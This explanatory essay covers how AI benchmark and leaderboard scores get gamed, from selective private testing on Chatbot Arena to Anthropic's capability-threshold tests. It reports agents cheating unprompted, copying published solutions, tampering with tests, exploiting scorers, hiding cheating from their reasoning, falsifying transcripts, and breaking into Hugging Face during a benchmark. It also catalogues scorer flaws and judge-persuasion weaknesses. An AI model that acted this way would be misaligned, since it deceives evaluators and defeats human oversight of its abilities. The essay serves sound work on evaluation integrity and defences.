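Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that several companies were testing unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 matches and recorded the models' responses about their identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's ranking for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

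Companies could see these models' scores privately and choose which model to release. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had the opportunity for best-of-*K* selection, but they could not measure how much Meta gained from it because they could not see the scores.

The researchers ran a small experiment to test the effect. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

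LMArena points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that publishes the higher of the two scores still benefits from the noise.

#### How large is the gain?

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of submitting more variants. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Messing's figures imply about 12 points for the same case, so the operator's estimate of pure luck looks sound. (MLCommons, an AI industry body, paid for Messing's work, and he has accepted a job at Google DeepMind.)

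The higher simulated gains are possible if voters like some variants more than others. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting noise adds an error of 5. The best measured score among 27 variants will then be about 41 points above the average, with about 39 of those points coming from a real difference in appeal and 2 from luck. Fresh votes would remove only the 2 points that came from luck.

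LMArena regards that kind of gain as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. This is reasonable if Arena voters want what the model's eventual users want. If they don't, testing 27 variants selects the one that gains most from the difference, and a rival that can test only one variant can't select this way.

#### Unequal access to data

Private testing also gives companies examples of what Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. The Cohere team raised its share of collected prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three variants instead of one.

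The team trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data to measure how much such data help. Raising the Arena share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. LMArena didn't show that the data were useless, however, and companies with many private variants would have had far more of them.

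The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. LMArena pointed to rules it had published in March 2024, and said any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. But it also promised that a future version of the rules would state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, so the existing rules presumably left this unclear.

#### What Arena changed

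LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 included that statement. It also introduced a public list of retired models and marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after its release.

Arena's current rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, keep these measures and also ban stopping the test of a public model once it has begun. Without that ban, a company could stop the test during a lucky run. A company that wants a score for a model just before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

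Arena's rules still set no fixed limit on private variants, and companies can withdraw unreleased models or keep their scores private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

How much fresh votes correct a lucky score depends on how Arena combines them with the old ones. Suppose a model gained 10 points by luck over 3,000 private votes and then receives 2,000 more votes. If Arena pools all 5,000, 6 of the 10 points will remain on average. If it uses only the fresh votes, none will remain on average.

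### Influence over the contents of an index

Companies may also help decide what an index measures, especially if the administrator needs their money. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why administrators are likely to be short of funds. In their model, a benchmark needs new questions close to the limit of what the best AI systems can do, and these become more expensive to write as the systems improve. Everyone who relies on the scores benefits from better questions, but the producer collects only part of the benefit, so it invests too little. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of spending, a producer who collects a fifth of it spends one twenty-fifth of the ideal amount.

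This result is theoretical and doesn't measure any administrator's shortfall. But AI companies pay for tests of their own models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to much of the collection, including solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used its access to raise that score, but outsiders who compared it with rivals' scores needed to know about the arrangement.

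An administrator can also change an index by removing entries. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47 names. About 64% of the 205 had downloadable weights or were fully open source. These counts show that the removals affected some kinds of developer more than others, but not that any company asked for them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that such removals can change the ranking of the remaining models.

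### Limiting the choice

Mullally and Rossi propose, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, that regulators require funds to compare each past return with the index they had declared at the time. A fund that changed its index after seven years would have to show the old index for those seven years and the new one from then on. It could still replace a poorly matched index, but it would gain nothing from the new index's poor past returns. The rule wouldn't stop a fund from choosing an easy index at the start, so investors would also need to check its holdings, as Cremers and colleagues did.

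An AI laboratory can commit itself in the same way by naming its tests, their versions, the prompts and the scoring settings before it sees any results. If it left out the prompts and scoring settings, it could use the tests it named and still try different prompts until one scored well by chance.

Publishing every submission would let readers judge how much selection there had been. If a company disclosed 27 variants and σ was 5, a reader could subtract 10 points from the best score, although this would be too much if the variants really differed. Retesting the winner on fresh data is more accurate because it removes the luck without assuming anything about the variants.

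A limit on submissions is cruder but requires no extra votes. Cutting the number from 27 to three reduces the expected luck from 2.00σ to 0.85σ. Getting the same reduction by collecting more votes would take about 5.6 times as many per model. However, a company could get around the limit by submitting under other names, or by using its own AI judge to pick three of hundreds of variants to send to Arena.

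#### The Ladder

Entrants can also use published scores to design their next submission, which can raise the score much more than picking the best of many. Suppose a contest has 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 100 sheets of random answers, and the best should score about 54%. If she reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets, the combined sheet should score about 60%, though she would still get only 50% on new questions.

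Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence against this in *The Ladder* (2015). The administrator handles each new submission as follows:

1. Score it on the hidden questions.
2. If it beats the entrant's best published score by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Most of the random sheets would now return the same number, so the entrant couldn't tell which ones to reverse. With a margin of 3 percentage points, her score could rise from 50% at most 16 times, however many sheets she submitted. Blum and Hardt prove that, for *k* submissions and *n* hidden questions, a suitable margin keeps the gap between the best published score and the best true score to the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The number of submissions therefore matters little, but halving this bound takes roughly eight times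 as many questions. They also give a version that sets the margin automatically with a significance test.

The Ladder also reduces simple best-of-*K* luck. If 27 equally good models enter one after another and the margin is 3σ, the expected gain falls from 2.00σ to about 0.6σ, ignoring rounding. However, small improvements go unrecognised. With a σ of 5 points, a model that was truly 10 points better than its predecessor would usually get no credit for it.

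Arena would have to apply the same rule to the results it shares privately. Otherwise, a company that saw 27 exact scores in private would submit the highest-scoring model as its first public entry, and the Ladder would have no earlier entry to compare it with.

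## Published tasks, answers and scoring code

The Ladder protects contests whose questions stay hidden, but the administrators of many AI benchmarks publish the tasks, and often the answers and scoring program too. Anyone can then rerun a test and check a claimed score, which is how outsiders found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. But the optimiser gets the same material, and with a public answer key, manipulating the score can take almost no effort.

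An optimiser can use this material in three ways:

- Training on test items: the model learns the tasks or their answers before the test.
- Solution lookup: the model finds an answer during the test, on the internet or in files it can reach.
- Scorer exploitation: the model gets the scoring program to accept work that doesn't do the task.

Looking up answers and exploiting the scorer matter more now that many benchmarks test agents, which can browse the web, run commands and edit files. Agents need these tools for realistic work but can also use them to cheat.

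### Training on test items

A developer can train on test items by accident. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include public test questions and their answers. This presumably explains why every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the tasks and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*. Its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*, so memorising adds *m*(1 − *a*).

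| Share the model can solve | Score after memorising 20% of the answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points |

If every model has memorised the same share of the answers, the weakest model gains the most, and the models look closer on the leaderboard than they are. The order can change if only some models have memorised answers. For example, a model that can solve 55% of the tasks and has memorised 20% of the answers scores 64%, which beats an uncontaminated model that can solve 60%. A ranking that combines many datasets is harder to top this way, since a typical model would have to train on 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects to lead on average score.

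If a model memorised an answer during training, the log of its test may not show it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published design and received full marks. Its log contains no search for a design, so the agent may have remembered one from training, but no one can confirm that from the log.

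### Looking up solutions during the test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old test records for cheating and published the results in November 2025. It used transcripts, which record a model's messages, its commands and the computer's replies. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method:

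1. Several AI reviewers read each transcript, along with the intended solution, the original score and a list of known cheats for that benchmark.
2. Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10.
3. CAISI counts a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.
4. A person checks every case in which cheating appears to have succeeded.

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives the share of runs that passed because of cheating. These figures are minimums, since the reviewers may have missed some cases.

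| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Read a later version of the software that contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software flaws) | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

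The first two rows are cases of solution lookup. CAISI points out that lookup works even if a benchmark is newer than the model. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded this way, and they were among the newest and most capable models in the sample. CAISI had not told the models to avoid online answers, so some of this cheating broke no stated rule.

These rates come from models that were available by 2025, and later cases have been much worse. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the software's change history. If it would have failed all of those problems without copying, its real score was about 61%.

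#### The July 2026 audit

Shao and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. They flagged a run only if it met three conditions:

1. The benchmark exposed a shortcut.
2. The agent used it, or the scorer itself was at fault.
3. The resulting work received credit that it hadn't earned.

An AI judge looked for evidence of each condition, and further checks compared its citations with the transcript, the submitted work and the score.

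The highest rate was on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, where Shao and colleagues flagged 331 of the 494 passing runs (67%). In most of the flagged runs, the agent had found the paper that the problem came from and copied its solution.

| Model | Runs | Passed | Passed without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 480 | 283 (59%) | 99 (21%) |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 480 | 211 (44%) | 64 (13%) |

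The last column probably understates what the models can do, because an agent that copied a solution might have been able to solve the task without copying. But anyone who read the pass rates as a measure of scientific reasoning would have been badly misled. Searching for a paper may be good research practice, and it spoils the measurement only because the benchmark is supposed to test independent reasoning.

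To test the judge, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. The judge correctly flagged 29 of the 38 runs that had copied a source and wrongly flagged 2 others, so the 67% is more likely too low than too high. The researchers excluded another three runs from the test because the model had answered from memory without using tools.

Frontier Science was an outlier. In the rest of the sample, the researchers flagged 100 of 1,891 runs, or 5.3%. Even that rate may be higher than in ordinary use, because five of the groups contained only runs they had picked out as suspicious. They flagged only 3 of 981 runs on the internal tests of the technology company Tencent. Keeping those tests private may have helped, but the researchers also flagged none of the 139 runs on MLS-Bench Lite, which is public. Some of the researchers work at Tencent, so they were auditing their employer's tests.

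### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

The last two rows of CAISI's table report cases of scorer exploitation. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 problems with repairs that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have worked as real solutions. CAISI found no such cases among the other four models, so the 0.2% average comes entirely from one model with a rate of 1%. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at least part of the cause.

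*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports on an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in April 2026. The team built it to get the highest possible score on eight benchmarks by exploiting their scorers, without solving any tasks. The agent scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop programs.

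The team then automated the audit with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark assigns scores, look for flaws, and write a program that exploits them. The program must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. In May, Wang and colleagues reported that BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and found 219 separate flaws, which they sorted into eight classes.

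| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference solution |
| Execution of submitted code | The scorer runs or interprets whatever the agent hands in |
| Open to persuasion | An AI judge can mistake text in an answer for instructions |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords are enough to pass |
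| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
| Misplaced trust | The scorer relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

A single flaw in the overall design mattered more than dozens of bugs in individual tasks because it made every task exploitable. Poor isolation and misplaced trust were the most common causes of near-perfect scores.

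When a coding agent patched the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, it found that the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing. Zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, though a different attacker might.

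Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut adds to a score:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score without it.

The reported values of *G* range from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest comes from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, against 0.403 for the others, so *G* is about 0.45. These figures show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they cover only five selected cases, one of which the researchers constructed. They don't measure how much the average published score is inflated.

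### What models do without being told to cheat

The Berkeley results show that a program built to exploit a scorer can get a false score, but not that any published score is false. Ordinary models try to solve the tasks and may never find the flaw.

Evidence from SWE-bench Verified supports the objection. BenchJack could pass nearly every task by exploiting the scorer, but Shao and colleagues found no scorer exploits in the 106 suspicious runs they examined. They flagged 23 of those runs, all because the agent had obtained an answer from outside. CAISI saw models try to change the tests, but this never worked because the benchmark restores the test files before scoring.

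Models do cheat unprompted, and some do it often. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five recent models hacking tasks with clear rules and didn't ask them to cheat. The Decoder reports how often they cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates look much higher than CAISI's, but the two bodies counted different things. CAISI counted runs that passed because of cheating, while AISI defines cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action that the model takes as a shortcut to its goal, so a failed attempt can count. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, every model tried at least once to guess an answer, and none guessed right.

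Models seem more likely to cheat when they can see the scoring function. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in more than 30% of runs. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. They had read the benchmark's published paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer.

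The objection is weaker still when a developer uses a benchmark's scorer as a training reward, because training reinforces any exploit the model happens to find. A flaw that is harmless in a one-off test could therefore ruin a training run. According to CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding agents that learned during training to pass tests without doing the requested work.

### How the rule on cheating changes the score

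An administrator that detects cheating has to decide what to do with the affected runs. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20%. If METR discards the cheating runs, the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the task is within the model's 50% horizon only in this case.

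METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR calculated the horizon under all three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

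The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although Sol's behaviour is the same in all of them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Counting the cheating as success would make Sol look like an enormous advance.

Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting it as success treats a trick as programming skill. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which made the confidence interval huge. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

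Counting detected cheating as failure may not be enough to discourage it in training. Suppose an honest success and an undetected cheat both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. If reviewers catch a share *d* of cheats, cheating earns 1 − *d* on average, while honest work earns the model's chance of success, *p*. Shao and colleagues' judge caught 76% of the copying in the hand-labelled runs. At that rate, cheating earns more than honest work on any task that the model has less than a 24% chance of solving. If a detected cheat instead earns −1, cheating earns 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52 on average, and honest work is always better. But this would also penalise honest runs that the judge wrongly flagged.

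### Defences and their cost to public checking

Administrators can hide the test items, replace them regularly, protect the scorer or read the transcripts. No single measure covers all three kinds of cheating, and some make it harder for outsiders to check a score.

| Defence | Training on test items | Solution lookup | Scorer exploitation | Cost to outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Prevents it while the items stay secret | Helps if the solutions aren't online | Little protection | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or answers |
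| Fresh items | Prevents it at first | Little protection | Little protection | Scores from different editions are hard to compare |
| Isolated scorer and no internet | No protection | Prevents most of it | Prevents tampering, but doesn't fix weak tests | Small, because the code can stay public |
| Transcript review | Rarely detects it | Detects much of it | Detects much of it | None, but sharing transcripts reveals test items |

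#### Held-out sets

A held-out set, whose items the administrator keeps secret, is the most direct protection against training on the test. It does little against scorer exploitation. The highest rate of cheating CAISI found, 4.8% on CVE-Bench, was on an internal version that included private tasks. Secrecy may not stop models from looking up answers either. If a programming task comes from the history of a real project, the fix is probably public even if the task is secret.

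Outsiders also have to trust the administrator. They can't look for faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, or see whether one company had early access, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath.

An administrator can publish part of the set and hide the rest. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the public tasks, and a model that does much better on them than on similar hidden tasks has probably been exposed to them before. This comparison needs many tasks, though. If a model solves about 60% of 400 public tasks and about 60% of 100 hidden ones, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a gap smaller than about 11 points would be weak evidence of contamination.

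#### Fresh items

New tasks prevent memorisation only until they too enter training data, so benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench replace their questions over time. Once an edition is no longer used for scoring, the administrator can publish it so that outsiders can still check the old scores.

A lower score on new tasks may just mean that they are harder. Suppose a model scores 72% on the old tasks and 60% on the new ones. An older model, which finished training before anyone wrote either set, scores 50% and 46%. The new tasks seem about 4 points harder, which leaves 8 points of the first model's 12-point drop to attribute to contamination. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount.

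New tasks don't fix flaws in a benchmark's design. Shao and colleagues warn that the same shortcut can still work on them, and that a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed. They recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, software or scorer change.

#### Isolated scoring and offline tests

Isolating the scorer means running it where the agent can't read or change it. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks with strong isolation were among those that stayed secure after patching. Where the agent and the scorer ran in the same process, patches were easy to bypass, and the administrator would have had to redesign the benchmark to secure it.

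This defence limits public checking the least. The administrator can still publish the scoring code, because the defence only requires that the agent can't access the running scorer. But isolation doesn't help if the tests accept bad work. A repair that only works for the values in a published test will pass however well the scorer is isolated. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding hidden tests with different values, which brings back a little secrecy.

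Cutting off the internet stops models from looking up answers online, and CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. For hacking tests, it lets models install software packages and visit approved sites, because they often have good reasons to do so. Offline tests are less realistic because a programmer's AI assistant usually has internet access, so an offline score may understate how useful the assistant is. Offline scores also can't be compared fairly with online ones. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and it discovered this only by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's instructions didn't clearly specify either set-up.

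Clear rules for the models also help, because a test with vague instructions partly measures how each model interprets them. CAISI now tells models that crashing a CVE-Bench server without using the intended flaw counts as failure. It has also dropped an overly broad rule that seemed to forbid reading the target's source code, as a human researcher normally would.

#### Transcript review

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that better design can't replace reading transcripts, because nobody can anticipate every shortcut and a passing score doesn't show how the agent earned it. Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. They found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had made leading agents look much less reliable than they were. The measured rate at which agents solved a task on all five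 attempts was nearly 50% too low.

Sharing transcripts also helps the public check results. SWE-bench stores transcripts for its leaderboard entries, so after users discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's history, others could check which scores this flaw had affected. The SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench leaderboards also release transcripts. But a transcript contains the task and often a solution, so publishing every transcript would expose a held-out set. CAISI suggests sharing a representative sample instead.

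Cheating can also go undetected in review. AISI reports that models often didn't mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

Agents may even falsify their transcripts. In the ExploitGym runs, METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents had looked for ways to alter their records because they thought the scorer would read them. Administrators who score transcripts give agents the same motive, so they need to keep a separate record that agents can't change.

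## Public indices in safety scores and capability thresholds

Published scores also help determine how carefully a developer must handle an AI system. Developers want high safety ratings because these reassure customers and regulators. But they may prefer to stay below the threshold on measures of dangerous capability, because a high score may oblige them to add costly safeguards or delay a release.

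Some of the usual defences against gaming backfire when a low score is the favourable one. Counting detected cheating as failure removes the benefit of cheating on a leaderboard, but on a measure of dangerous capability it makes the model look safer, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A company that advertises a high score on a public index can hardly report a low one to a regulator, which gives some protection. That protection is weaker if the threshold depends on a private version of the index, which Anthropic uses.

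### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Average scores are a poor way to compare models over several years, because old models took easy tests and new ones take hard tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models and benchmarks on a single scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of mathematics questions, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

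expected score = σ(*a* × (θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The number *a* sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Arena's vote ranking uses the same curve, with a second model in place of the benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

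Take two invented benchmarks with *a* = 0.2.

| Model's ability | Score on an easy benchmark (difficulty 140) | Score on a hard benchmark (difficulty 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 155 | 95% | 50% |

A score of 27% on the hard benchmark implies an ability of 150, even for a model that was never tested on the easy one. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores.

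The easy benchmark is nearly useless for estimating the strongest model's ability. At an ability of 155, a one-percentage-point error in the easy score shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the same error in the hard score. The index therefore needs tests whose difficulty is close to the newest models' ability, and few exist.

Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five or six months of progress at the recent rate.

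Old scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. In the earlier table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.03. In the September data, they score 153.06 and 153.31, which reverses their order. A safety rule with a threshold of 153.5 would have applied to Gemini 3 Pro under the earlier scores but not under the September ones.

### Looking for a doubling in the pace of progress

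Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, sets a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them.

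Only acceleration that AI itself causes counts. A rule based only on the overall pace would have been triggered when reasoning models arrived. Epoch found that progress sped up then on three of its four measures. The ECI's rate of increase more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14, but the likely cause was a new way of training models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners that April, introduces a test based on its own version of the ECI. The steps are:

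1. Combine internal results with Epoch's public ones, about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and fit the formula.
2. Take the highest-scoring setting of each Anthropic model and drop any model that didn't beat its predecessors.
3. Pick an earlier model as the break point and fit one straight line before it and another after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means that the pace has doubled.

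The break point matters a great deal. Suppose a company's best score is 130 at the start, 142 after 12 months, 148 after 18 and 154 after 20. For simplicity, each slope here is measured from the first point to the last.

| Break point | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 12 points a year | 18 points a year | 1.5 |
| Month 18 | 12 points a year | 36 points a year | 3.0 |

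Anthropic tried three break points, the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Whether the ratio was above 2 therefore depended on the choice of break point, which the policy had not specified.

AI could be speeding up progress even if the overall pace hasn't increased, although Anthropic treats a steady pace as ruling this out. If human research alone would now slow to 7 points a year and AI assistance doubles that to 14, the line stays straight and the slope ratio stays at 1. This is plausible, because Anthropic wrote in September that using its own models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress.

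### Why Anthropic set the ratio aside

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI hadn't doubled it. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people behind the gains, who credited human research and said the models of the time had helped little. Anthropic concedes that this is also the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details would reveal sensitive research.

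It also points out that the slope leading up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave, and that Mythos Preview's own contribution can appear only in its successors. The test can therefore detect a feedback loop only some time after the loop has begun, but Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger in the early stages.

Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so progress doesn't speed up by the same factor. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed.

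Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the staff probably overestimate their gains. He prefers a productivity multiplier of 1.6, which he thinks would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If multiplying productivity by *u* multiplies progress by *u*ᵉ, the two sets of figures imply quite different exponents.

| Whose estimate | Exponent *e* | Progress if productivity rises fourfold | Productivity gain needed for a doubling |
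|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 40-fold |
| Todd | 0.39 | 1.7 times | 6-fold |

Both put Mythos Preview below the threshold. But if Todd's exponent and the staff's fourfold estimate are right, one modest improvement would be enough to reach the threshold.

Anthropic's remaining argument is that early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview proved overstated on investigation. Often the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only the positive claims, so the check could lower its estimate of the model's contribution but not raise it.

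Anthropic based the decision less on any of this than on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that Mythos Preview was nowhere near replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. One of 18 staff surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could no longer rule out the capability with the automated research tasks it once used, because the model had beaten the best human results on all of them. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

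### What the later system cards concluded

Little new evidence of acceleration appeared over the next few months. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did not advance the company's frontier, so it would have dropped out at step 2. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 also did not reach the threshold.

By September there were enough models to re-examine the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a score of 161.98 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0), compared with 159.46 for Mythos 5 and 160.73 for Opus 5. All these models lie above the old trend line by a similar margin, and Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the line without making it steeper.

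That reading fits the published points. It also shows a weakness in Anthropic's test, which now requires a "sustained" doubling. Suppose the trend is 14 points a year and two separate jumps add another 7 points each. The year's progress has doubled, but each jump could be treated as a one-off and included in the next baseline. A fixed rule, such as comparing the total points gained over the last 12 months with those gained over the 24 months before, would leave less room for argument.

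Anthropic has meanwhile become less confident. In its August risk report, it rated the danger from automated research as low but noted early signs of potential acceleration. The public version omits many of the report's leading indicators, and Anthropic acknowledges that the indicators lag, so it would have trouble measuring a very recent change.

### What the judged party gets to choose

In a financial benchmark, the administrator and the optimiser are usually different bodies. Anthropic has both roles for its own index, since it chooses the inputs, computes the number, writes the link rule, and faces the consequences if the index crosses the threshold.

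| Choice | How it could keep a model below the threshold | What has been documented |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Leave out the kind of task at which the model improved most | Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. Nothing shows that it picked tests to lower the score |
| Break point | Report only the one with the lowest ratio | Anthropic published the whole range |
| Attribution | Credit people with work that AI did | Outsiders can't check the public account. Nothing shows that it is false |
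| Test settings | Give the model too little time, memory or help | A bug gave some models a fifth of their available context. Anthropic found it, reran the tests and published new scores |

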